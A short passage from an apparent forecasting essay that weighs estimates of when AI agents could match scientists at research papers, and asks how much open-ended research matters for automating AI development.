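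The failures cast more doubt on the lowest versions of the estimate. With the corrected constants and the median slowdown from Epoch's poll, the models of 2026 would already have had roughly enough effective compute to match scientists on an average paper, but the agents' papers fell far short of the scientists' standard. Two papers can't rule out those low estimates, especially since both questions came from work aimed at a top conference. But they are a reason to doubt that developers have already passed the threshold.

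It is also unclear how much good papers matter for automating AI research, which was the Skeptic's reason for caring about them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about Kirgis and colleagues' study, reports that many tests over the past year have found that agents can make progress on AI research tasks with easily checked results, such as training a small model faster. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research and how much comes from improving well-defined measures. If most of it comes from improving such measures, AI could greatly speed up its own development before it can reliably write a good paper.
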